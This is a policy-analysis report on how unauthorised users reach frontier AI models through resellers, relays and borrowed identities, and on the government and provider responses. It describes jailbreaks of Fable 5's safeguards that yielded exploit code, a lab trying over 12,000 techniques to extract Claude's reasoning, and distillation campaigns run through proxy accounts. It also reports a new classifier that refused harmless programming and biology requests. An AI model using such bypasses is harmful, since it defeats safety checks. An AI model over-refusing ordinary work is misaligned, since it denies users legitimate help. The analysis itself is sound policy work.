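Banks have dealt with hired account holders for much longer than AI providers have. Their KYC rules mostly follow standards set by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. These standards require a bank to identify both the customer and the beneficial owner, the real person who ultimately owns or controls the customer or for whom someone carries out a transaction. The bank must also understand what the account is for and keep checking that the transactions fit that purpose.

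The second half of that definition is close to the question of who the end user is. If a student opens a bank account and a stranger moves money through it, the bank is supposed to find out who the stranger is.

| What a bank does | Closest practice at Anthropic or OpenAI | What the AI provider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the customer | ID and business checks | A check on every customer |
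| Identifies the beneficial owner | Anthropic's ownership rule and its ban on misstating end users | A standard request for the names of owners or end users |
| Learns what the account is for | Applications for the cyber programmes | A reliable statement of purpose for ordinary accounts |
| Monitors transactions | Classifiers and tools that link accounts | A known purpose to compare most traffic with |
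| Examines other banks that use its services | Terms that also cover a reseller's customers | A duty on the reseller to verify those customers |

Of the checks banks use, ongoing monitoring carries over best to AI providers. A provider normally has the text of each request, whereas a bank sees a payment's amount, date and other party. A provider can also repeat a selfie check months later. This would make it more expensive for a broker to hire someone to pass the checks, because the broker would have to keep her available instead of paying her once.

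Identifying a company's owners would also carry over fairly well, at least for large contracts. A business customer can name its owners, and the provider can check those names against official registers where they exist. This check wouldn't expose the independent reseller from the earlier example, though, because its local owners really do own it.

AI providers differ from banks in other ways. Banks are legally required to check customers and can be punished if they don't, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI set most of these checks themselves. A bank can also sometimes freeze money before it leaves, but a provider that closes an account can't take back the answers the user already has.

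Even a check against government records doesn't settle who later uses the account. Singapore requires Carousell, an online marketplace, to verify some sellers against such records. The Ministry of Home Affairs announced in *Enhanced Verification Measures by Carousell Under the E-Commerce Code* (2025) that the company had promised extra safeguards because verified accounts could still be misused for scams. Three months later, a member of parliament complained of "increasing misuse" of these accounts in a question recorded in the ministry's *Status of step-up measures to be implemented by Carousell* (2026), though "increasing" was his word and not an official statistic.

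### Should resellers have to know their customers?

Banks often serve other banks, whose customers they never meet. If those customers can directly use an account at the first bank, a Financial Action Task Force rule requires the first bank to satisfy itself that the second has checked them and can provide the relevant information on request.

An AI provider could ask the same of its resellers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* already applies to people who reach Claude through authorised resellers. But unless a reseller must also verify its end users, it can obey the policy's ban on misstating who they are by truthfully saying that it doesn't know.

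The duty to check identities would have to depend on what the end user can do. A translation app gives its users translations, so asking each of them for a passport would be absurd. An aggregator's customer can send the model almost anything, in bulk, so the case for a check is much stronger. The aggregator could keep each customer's name and send the provider only a code that stays the same across requests. The provider could then tell apart customers who share an account, and ask for a name only when one of them caused concern. This would also partly address the American agencies' complaint that aggregators hide their users' details.

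A covert relay would ignore the duty, as it already ignores the ban on resale. But honest resellers could answer questions about a suspicious customer, which would make them easier to tell apart from covert relays. Dishonest resellers could invent answers, so the provider would need to audit some of them. The duty would also be harder on a two-person company, which can't afford a compliance department as a large aggregator can.

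### What the checks cost other people

An ID check links a legal name and a face to an account that may contain months of private conversation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June to cover ID scans and selfies. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data or share it for marketing. An earlier version of *Identity verification on Claude* allowed Persona to use the data to improve its fraud prevention, and the current version still allows use for fraud prevention. A user who submits a passport to keep a subscription may not expect that use.

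Anthropic's separate age check is much less intrusive. Yoti, which runs it, deletes the images as soon as it has checked the user's age, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. The same approach wouldn't work as well for account fraud, because somebody has to keep a record of earlier faces or documents to notice that one person has verified five accounts, and a reviewer needs evidence to reconsider a ban. Keeping a limited record for a published period would be easier to defend than keeping full images for an undisclosed one.

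The checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts digital IDs or temporary paper ones, so somebody waiting for a replacement card may have no acceptable document. OpenAI takes residence permits and work authorisation cards, which helps migrants, but the document must come from a country it supports. An independent security researcher can prove her identity and still not qualify for Anthropic's higher cyber tiers.

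Passing the check doesn't guarantee access either. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, a supported country, who said that Anthropic suspended his paid account immediately after he submitted his passport. Nobody has established that his nationality was the reason. Kommersant reports that some Russians said on social media that they kept their access after passing.

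The people who lend their faces may be harmed the most, and they gain the least. Qian warns that brokers can resell faces collected for AI accounts, and that others could use them to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes. She doesn't document a case of this happening to someone recruited for Claude. The risk is still serious for a worker who knows the broker only from a group chat and can't ask for her picture to be deleted. If the buyer uses the account for a crime, an investigator will also find her name first.

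Investigators should therefore treat the verified holder of a suspicious account as a possible witness or victim before treating her as the operator. She may know who recruited her and how they paid. Banning her for life would punish the person who received the smallest share of the money. If the provider limits verifications as OpenAI does, she may also have used up her only chance to verify her own account.

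## What have governments done, and what could they do?

In June 2026 the US government briefly restricted use of two of Anthropic's models by nationality. Anthropic couldn't apply that test to its users, so it closed the models to everyone. A passport check shows the account holder's nationality, but not who will use the account. Most other American measures have dealt with copying by Chinese laboratories or with the chips those laboratories rent, and few bind the people who run relays.

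### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of vetted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

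The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Steptoe, a law firm, cites an Axios report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials.

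Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If those tests were sound, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 didn't keep this particular ability from anyone in China. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and officials may have worried about what else the technique could unlock. Steptoe reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration, while a group of security leaders led by Alex Stamos urged it to lift the controls, arguing that they hurt defenders.

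### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

Under the US "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order's definition of a foreign person covered anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as organisations not incorporated in the United States. To comply without a licence, Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality and, for non-citizens, their immigration status.

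Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time for a model it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its ID checks covered only selected users. Checking everyone would still have produced mistakes in both directions, because a Chinese passport doesn't show whether its holder is a lawful American resident, and an American who passes a check can lend the account to someone in Shanghai.

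The problem was worse with business customers. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that their foreign staff might be using the two models indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents. The maker of a translation app that used one of them would have had to ask its users for their citizenship or switch to another model.

The shutdown did stop covert access. For 18 days no relay could supply Fable 5, because Anthropic supplied it to nobody.

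### Is answering a prompt an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that such a risk had some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreigner.

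It is also doubtful that anything was exported. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access is not a release. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but doesn't see the model's weights or source code. According to Mayer Brown, three BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls.

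Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to reply that giving a user access to a model counts as a release, because a user who asks enough questions can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. It responds that the regulations exclude object code, the version of software a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. This comparison works well for a single user but less well for a laboratory that collects tens of millions of answers and trains on them. Commerce would therefore probably have had a better argument for an order aimed at such laboratories than for one aimed at all foreigners.

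In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. According to Harvard Law Review, he has also suggested that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. On that theory, BIS could restrict help with missiles but not spreadsheets, but the June letter covered the models as a whole.

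Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge to vacate the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers (The Next Web, 2026). The case was dismissed after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented the company. No court ruled on the argument, so BIS could send another such letter.

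### How access came back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed closed. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

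Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which by its own figures blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The system sends a blocked request to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- earlier access for officials to test new models and their safeguards
- prompt warnings about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
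- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry

According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless programming requests more often, and some users complained that the model now refused basic biology questions.

None of these published terms required Anthropic to check anyone's nationality. The government first restricted who could use the models, then settled for changes to what Fable 5 would do and more influence over future releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also went through a government preview before their wider release in July. By October the administration had a framework for releasing AI models but had not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers and whether it prevents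 companies from sharing models with other governments.

### Persons and companies

The June order would have covered all four account holders in the earlier example of the Shanghai software firm. The firm, its Singapore subsidiary and the locally owned reseller are all foreign organisations, and the freelancer is a foreign person unless he is American. Because the order applied to all foreign persons and organisations, it closed gaps left by country lists and ownership rules, but it also restricted a hospital in Toronto as much as a weapons laboratory in Beijing. One speaker on Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026) complained that Canadians had lost access to the models while the chips used to make them could still reach China through loopholes.

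The order changed whom the rule covered, but not what Anthropic could observe about its customers. A foreign operator could still have registered a shell company in the United States, put a U.S. citizen in charge and forwarded requests from abroad. That might well have broken the law, but Anthropic would have seen an American customer.

Since July the United States has again relied mainly on companies to choose their customers, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. It notes that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to China's armed forces. That list restricts what the Defense Department buys, but doesn't stop OpenAI or Google from serving the firms' Singapore subsidiaries. OpenAI did suspend API users affiliated with Alibaba, but for suspected distillation, not because of who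 owned them.

An ownership rule written into law would be much narrower than the June order. Providers would have to check companies instead of hundreds of millions of people, and Canadians would keep their access. The rule would still miss independent resellers and freelancers.

### What the April memorandum set in motion

The White House had already taken a milder approach to Chinese distillation. On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, it concerns adversarial distillation by foreign entities that use coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards).

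According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum, NSTM-4, commits the administration to tell AI companies what it knows about the campaigns, including the tactics and the people behind them. Officials are also to help companies coordinate their defences, develop best practices with industry and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. NSTM-4 creates no penalty and no duty for a provider or a relay operator. It covers only industrial-scale copying, so it doesn't apply to a student who buys a small amount of Claude access from a relay.

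The next day, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Government Executive (2026) reported that a June national security memorandum directed the defence secretary and the director of the National Security Agency to work with companies on protecting models from theft and copying. The September advisory on six Chinese companies supplied some of the promised information and advice.

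Providers have been slower to share information with each other. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report that the companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, exchanged little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The article recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission declare narrow security sharing acceptable, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014, and that Congress protect it by law. This would take few resources and could help investigators considerably when an operator spreads accounts across several providers.

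The commitment to accountability has produced less. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* called for specific mechanisms and for policy that connects distillation with access to advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. In November, The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that officials had still not taken punitive action against them. Officials were discussing a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

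### Does Washington already have the tools?

Feldman and his co-authors, Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao, argued in November 2026 that the US government should target the resale network, whereas most official statements had focused on the laboratories. The resellers they describe advertise openly, take yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. The table lists the main tools governments could use against the network.

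| Tool | Status | Whom it binds | Weakness abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on using a model | Lifted for Fable 5 and Mythos 5; House passed a remote-access bill in January 2026 | Providers | The provider may not know that the end user is foreign |
| Export controls on renting chips | Rule issued on 16 November 2026 | Chip sellers and data centres | Doesn't cover the use of a hosted model |
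| Customer identification by cloud companies | Proposed in January 2024; not final a year later | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Relies on checks by foreign resellers |
| Sanctions and trade blacklists | Existing powers; further bill cleared a House committee in April 2026 | People and companies that deal with a listed party | Operators can use new, unlisted companies |
| Fraud and computer-crime law | In force | Individual offenders | Suspects may be out of reach |
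| Action on payments | Possible through sanctions | Banks and payment companies | Customers in China pay through Chinese apps |

#### Export controls and chips

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to items that export law already covers. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence against the legal basis for the June order, since Congress would have little need to grant BIS a power it already had. If the bill passed, BIS would still have to decide which models needed a licence and for which users. A nationality test would have the same problem as in June.

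The rule of 16 November also concerns "remote access", but to chips rather than AI models. Voice of America's Ukrainian service reports that American suppliers must get permission before they sell advanced chips to data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips provide. Data centres must also check who owns or controls their customers. A programmer in Shenzhen who asks Claude to fix a bug isn't renting chips in this sense, so the rule doesn't apply to him or to the relay he uses.

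The chip rule could still limit what a laboratory does with copied answers, because the laboratory needs chips to train on them. The rule is meant to limit the use of American chips to train Chinese models, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented computing abroad supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. It also notes that the rule does not cover computing rented inside the United States, so Chinese companies might rent in northern Virginia instead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had called the June order's deemed-export controls "just absurd", welcomed this rule as imperfect progress. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security.

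#### Checks by cloud companies

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and make their foreign resellers do the same. The Biden administration left office a year later without issuing a final rule. The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose. It would have applied to a relay operator who rented an American server, but probably not to someone who only subscribed to a finished model.

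To apply the idea to relays, a government would have to extend it to companies that sell model access, including aggregators. The duty would be easiest to enforce against companies with an office and assets in the United States, but it would do little about covert relays abroad.

#### Sanctions and blacklists

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act has the most direct provision on intermediaries. Representatives introduced it on 15 April 2026, according to The Next Web, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. It still has to pass both chambers. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify who has carried out extraction attacks on American models and who has acted as a "fraudulent account network provider". That term could cover an account farm or a relay operator as well as a laboratory.

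Under the bill, officials would publish a list of attackers and decide whether to add them and certain majority-owned affiliates to the Entity List, an export blacklist. The president could also freeze their property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but wouldn't have to. Just Security supports this discretion because it would let officials offer to withhold sanctions if a company stopped copying. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the government had put no Chinese AI company on the Entity List over distillation.

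The Entity List restricts exports, so a listed laboratory might still lawfully buy answers from Claude unless using a hosted model counts as an export. IEEPA sanctions would also cover payments and hosting, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But IEEPA has an exception for "informational materials", and according to the Harvard Law Review, a model's answers arguably fall within it.

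Sanctions would hurt a large company with foreign customers and bank accounts much more than an intermediary working alone in Beijing. That person may have no American property to freeze and can start again under another name, as blacklisted Chinese technology companies have done with new subsidiaries.

#### Prosecution

Breaking a provider's terms isn't in itself a crime, although Feldman and his co-authors call the resellers' sales illegal. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* distinguishes offences such as credit card theft from conduct that only violates a provider's terms. The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person entitled to obtain information from a computer doesn't break the main computer-crime statute merely by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose.

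Prosecutors would have the clearest case against someone who used stolen keys or cards. An operator who invented a startup to collect thousands of dollars in free credits might face a fraud charge. Prosecutors would have a much weaker case against an operator who opened accounts under real names and paid full price, even if every customer was in China.

Suspects in China are also hard to bring to trial, because the United States has no extradition treaty with the country. Some of the people who supply their infrastructure live elsewhere, where police can sometimes arrest them. The alleged operator of the Kimwolf botnet, for example, was arrested in Ottawa, although nobody has shown that the botnet carried traffic to frontier models.

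#### Payments

A relay handles two sets of payments. Its customers in China can pay through domestic apps, which American authorities can't easily direct. The operator or his suppliers then have to pay the provider, often with virtual cards. Some of the companies that issue or process those cards need access to American banks, so they are the more promising target. Pressure on them would raise costs for relays that pay for their accounts, but wouldn't affect those that run on free credits or stolen keys. Tracing cryptocurrency could help to identify an intermediary's customers.

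### Objections to a crackdown

Blacklists, sanctions and prosecutions all act on supply, and according to an article in Lawfare, they can't change the incentives inside China. While Washington debated penalties, Chinese cities were competing to reward AI developers, and Beijing was handing out vouchers for computing power. The argument is a serious objection to the hope that sanctions will persuade laboratories to stop copying, but it matters less if the aim is only to make relays more expensive.

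Another article in Lawfare points out that the relay market doesn't depend on laboratories alone. This is a good reason to concentrate on intermediaries, as Feldman and his co-authors do. Investigators would probably disrupt the market more by pursuing the account farms and card suppliers that serve many relays than by closing relays one at a time, especially if the suppliers are in countries willing to cooperate.

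Some of the burden would fall on American companies. Industry groups have complained that the model-theft bill would create work for cloud providers. Just Security supports the bill but agrees that cloud companies, intermediaries and model platforms would have to screen their customers more carefully. Full sanctions on Alibaba or Moonshot would also raise questions for American firms that have built products on those companies' freely downloadable models.

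Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses Washington of a double standard for calling it fair use when American laboratories train on the world's writing, but an attack when Chinese laboratories train on American models' answers. The accusation could make it harder to win foreign support for penalties on distillation. It is a weak objection to penalties for using stolen cards, stolen keys or false identities, because using them is wrong whatever the buyer does with the answers.

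### China's law on unregistered AI services

China already has a law that its authorities could use against relays, the generative AI measures of 2023. Lawfare explains that a company must undergo a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering an AI service to the public. By the end of 2025, developers had filed more than 700 models. Products must display their filing numbers, so an inspector can check a service without examining its software.

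A relay that sells Claude to the Chinese public falls under these rules, and would struggle to comply because Anthropic refuses to serve China. But the 2023 measures exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a company whose engineers buy from a relay may not be breaking them. Some buyers and sellers may also break China's separate rules on getting past its internet controls.

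Chinese authorities appear to enforce the filing rules much more firmly against Chinese developers than against relays. Sellers who advertise publicly and take payment through China's main payment apps evidently don't expect to be caught. That fits Qian's impression that Beijing has little desire to cut its developers off from American models.

To push demand towards Chinese chips, Beijing has discouraged its own laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200s, and it could decide to protect Chinese models in the same way. Chinese regulators could then order shopping sites to remove listings for access to restricted models and payment apps to close the sellers' accounts, neither of which an American court or agency can easily do.

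## How far do these measures hold against a determined actor?

Closing one account may end a hobbyist's access for weeks but hardly affects a laboratory with thousands of accounts. How well a measure holds depends on the actor's budget, how much usage they need, how well they cope with interruptions and how much they have to hide. The table compares four kinds of actor, based on judgements about typical cases rather than measurements.

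| | Single developer | Commercial reseller | Rival laboratory | State service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Hundreds of dollars a month, sometimes more | What customers will pay | Millions of dollars | Price hardly matters |
| Volume needed | One person's work | All its customers' work | Millions of exchanges | Often a few long projects |
| Tolerance of interruption | Moderate | Low | High | High in research, low during an operation |
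| Need for secrecy | Low | Must hide its accounts but attract customers | High while collecting | High, even about its questions |
| Measures that bind most | Loss of accounts | Fast bans, a new identity for each account | Linking accounts, hiding the model's reasoning | Refusals, vetting |

Xiaopai Liu, who runs an AI image service with four employees, told Cheng that he usually needs six or seven accounts on Claude's Max plan and has lost nearly 20 to bans. For a while he replaced each one. The bans didn't end his access, but Anthropic may still lose his business. Liu added three Gemini accounts after a new Gemini model explained a fault that Claude had missed, and he said that if he loses another Claude account, he might spend the money on Gemini instead. Google doesn't serve mainland China either, so he would be moving from one American provider that bars him to another.

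Resellers are more exposed to these measures because they must recover the cost of every account from customers who leave when the service fails. Identity checks add to that cost, although one broker told Cheng that he negotiates bulk rates and charges individuals more.

Banning accounts mostly just delays a laboratory that is collecting answers to train a model, since answers collected a month later work as well. Limits on what the answers contain are harder to get around by buying accounts. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic now stops older Claude models from reading the reasoning of newer ones, and that only the organisation that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the resulting record of the model's reasoning.

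State services can prepare for interruptions too. The hackers in Changsha, whose work Anthropic describes as espionage, saved their target lists, stolen credentials and instructions between sessions so that they could resume where they had stopped. If the group keeps these records on its own machines, it needs to do little more than buy another account to continue after losing one.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for a state service, because the provider and any relay operator can read its questions. Anthropic writes that researchers accidentally reveal secrets in their requests, and that providers can see activity that even governments can't. So a careful service has reason to keep its most sensitive work off hosted models even when it can reach them.

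### What an account costs per dollar of usage

The following model is illustrative, and its inputs are assumptions. It values usage at the provider's official price:

Cost per dollar of usage = cost of the account ÷ (daily usage × days until the ban)

Suppose an account costs $220 and delivers $100 worth of usage a day. The $220 covers a $200 monthly subscription and the $20 that one shop listed for an identity check in November, according to Cheng.

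| Time until the ban | Usage obtained | Cost per dollar of usage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $3,000 | 7 cents |
| 22 days | $2,200 | 10 cents |
| 3 days | $300 | 73 cents |
| 2.2 days | $220 | $1.00 |
| 1 day | $100 | $2.20 |
| 2 hours | $8.33 | $26.40 |

A reseller who charges a tenth of the official price needs each account to last 22 days to break even. If accounts last only 2.2 days, the reseller has to charge the full official price to break even, and a customer who could buy from the provider has no financial reason to use the reseller.

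The result depends heavily on the inputs. A stolen key may cost the thief very little, so he can profit even if it works for only an hour. The assumed $100 a day may also be too low for heavy users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of its models a day, at list prices, in October. At that rate, a $220 account would pay for itself in 2.2 hours, although a flat-fee subscription would probably reach its limit first.

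An operator who uses each account less per day may keep it longer, but then needs more accounts for the same work. Detection can therefore limit unauthorised use even when it doesn't lead to a ban.

### Why speed matters more than the number of bans

The next table applies the same assumptions to three hypothetical operators over 30 days. Each operator replaces an account as soon as the provider bans it.

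| Accounts running at once | Days until each ban | Bans a month | Operator's cost | Usage obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 | $2,200 | $30,000 |
| 100 | 30 | 100 | $22,000 | $300,000 |
| 10 | 3 | 100 | $22,000 | $30,000 |

The last two operators lose the same number of accounts and spend the same amount, but one gets ten times as much usage as the other. Nobody could tell the two apart from the number of bans alone. That number may rise because the provider has become faster at banning accounts, because more people are opening bad accounts, or both.

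Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. Both totals cover violations of every kind, and neither indicates how long the accounts had worked before they were banned. The median time from an account's first request to its ban, or the usage it obtained in that time, would be a much better measure of the cost to resellers.

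How quickly a provider closes accounts also matters against a laboratory, though perhaps more because of the number of accounts it would need than the money. Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 accounts at its peak. If each account cost $220 and lasted 30 days, keeping 3,500 running for 90 days would take 10,500 accounts and $2.3 million. If each lasted three days, it would take 105,000 accounts and $23.1 million. A large technology company could afford either sum, but it would have more trouble getting 105,000 accounts in three months, particularly if a different person had to show an identity card and their face for each one.

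### Paying more than the official price

Some customers still have a reason to stay with a reseller whose costs rise above the official price. A programmer in Shanghai, for example, can't buy from Anthropic at any price, so he weighs the reseller's price against what the model is worth to him and against the next best model he can get.

Liu told Cheng that some of the problems he gives to AI models would stump even a programmer who earns 50,000 yuan (about $7,500) a month. In the illustrative model, if bans came after one day, usage worth $100 a day would cost $6,600 over 30 days. That is more than twice the official price, and many hobbyists would give up long before paying that much, but it is still less than the programmer's monthly pay.

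A laboratory may be willing to pay even more. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of the team's staff. The questions were hypothetical and the respondents build such agents, so the percentages may be inflated. They still suggest that the official price is a poor guide to what a competitor would pay.

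Making unauthorised access more expensive will first drive away users who want it because it is cheap. Those who remain will tend to have the most money or the strongest need, so a provider that sees its total unauthorised traffic fall can't assume that the most worrying part has fallen by the same proportion.

### Millions of exchanges or a few answers

Distillation is hard to hide because it takes so many requests. Anthropic's February report describes more than 150,000 exchanges in DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest for which Anthropic has published a count. A provider can compare that many requests across accounts, although detection errors make it risky to act on one signal alone.

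Someone who wants help with a dangerous experiment may need only a few answers, and can get those before the provider bans the account. Anthropic says it often bans distillers within two hours, but even a ban that fast would not have stopped the relay customer who drafted a grant application on orthopoxviruses in about an hour.

An account ban may achieve little against persistent users. Within weeks of Anthropic banning the platform for biologists in May 2026, its operator was developing it through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists who used the platform still reached Anthropic's models through partners that retained no data. According to Anthropic, the chikungunya research continued to advance, and Claude gave editorial help on its outputs.

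In such cases, providers have to rely on the model's own refusals and the filters around it. Anthropic's biological filter had blocked the original chikungunya request regardless of who sent it. But the two projects on venoms and toxins went largely unimpeded. Anthropic explains that it designed the filter to stop novices from developing known biological weapons, whereas these were experts studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. It concludes that a filter can't reliably identify a user's intent in such fields, and that the most advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only to vetted users. Vetting requires the provider to establish who is really behind the account.

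Good refusals can also make a low-volume user easier to find, because he has to keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, he would need 100 attempts on average, and Anthropic would charge him for some of the blocked requests. But attempts aren't independent, because someone who finds wording that works can reuse it or pass it on. A laboratory that tested more than 12,000 techniques for extracting Claude's reasoning did this.

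Refusals do much less against distillation, because the individual requests are usually harmless. Anthropic says the original model's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. It also found in its own research that distilling a frontier model can help give the copy dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, but it hasn't published figures for this finding. If the finding is right, a provider that refuses every dangerous question could still pass on dangerous skills through millions of harmless answers, and only controls on the volume and content of those answers would help.

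Much use falls between these cases. A programmer who asks for help with an ordinary bug through a relay sends too little traffic to stand out and nothing that a model should refuse. The same is true of an engineer at a barred company or an official who wants a summary of public documents. Neither volume detection nor refusals can enforce a region restriction against such people. The provider has to rely on what it can learn about the account, but the account holder may not be the end user, which is how people get around these restrictions in the first place.

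### Do the strictest tiers hold?

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said that only one of the misuse cases, a case of distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Fable relies on stronger safeguards and Mythos on vetting. Anthropic also said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

The exception, Zhipu's abandoned attempt on Fable, is the best evidence that the safeguards made a difference. Anthropic says it then saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. Filters also limited the avian influenza researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5.

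Less flattering explanations could also account for the lack of other cases. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was unavailable for 18 days during the government's order, so the public could use it on only 66 of those 274 days. Fable 5 was also expensive. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Fable 5, which would make Fable about one and a half times as expensive as Opus.

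How surprising the absence is depends on Fable's share of use, which Anthropic didn't give. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 30 misuse cases and that misuse was spread across models in proportion to traffic. If Fable had 5 per cent of the traffic, the chance of finding no cases on it would be 21 per cent. If it had 20 per cent, the chance would be about 0.12 per cent. Anthropic also selected its cases for being notable or new, and misuse of its best public model would have been both, so the absence is somewhat more surprising than it would be in a random sample.

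Anthropic may also have missed something. This explanation is weaker for Fable than for Mythos, because Fable's additional filters should have made misuse easier to notice than on older models, while Anthropic lets some vetted organisations using Mythos opt out of data retention. The American agencies' allegation about Moonshot and Fable 5, if true, would be a second case. Anthropic's statement concerns misuse, so someone without permission could still have got in and done nothing that Anthropic would have listed.

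Vetting may have protected Mythos mainly by deterring attacks. Distillation takes a huge number of requests, which would stand out among a small group of known customers. Readers could better judge whether the tiers hold if Anthropic published the number of misuse cases per million requests for each model over the same months.

Zhipu may have got what it wanted despite retreating from Fable. It was preparing to release GLM-5.3, which later ranked first among open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on the research institute Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability. This is what one would expect if strict safeguards at one company pushed a distiller towards another, but it doesn't prove that the copied answers helped, since Zhipu has its own engineers and data.

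### Open-weight models as a substitute

Providers cannot cut off access to an open-weight model by closing accounts, because people with enough computing power can run it privately and remove its refusals. The effect of restricting hosted models therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind them.

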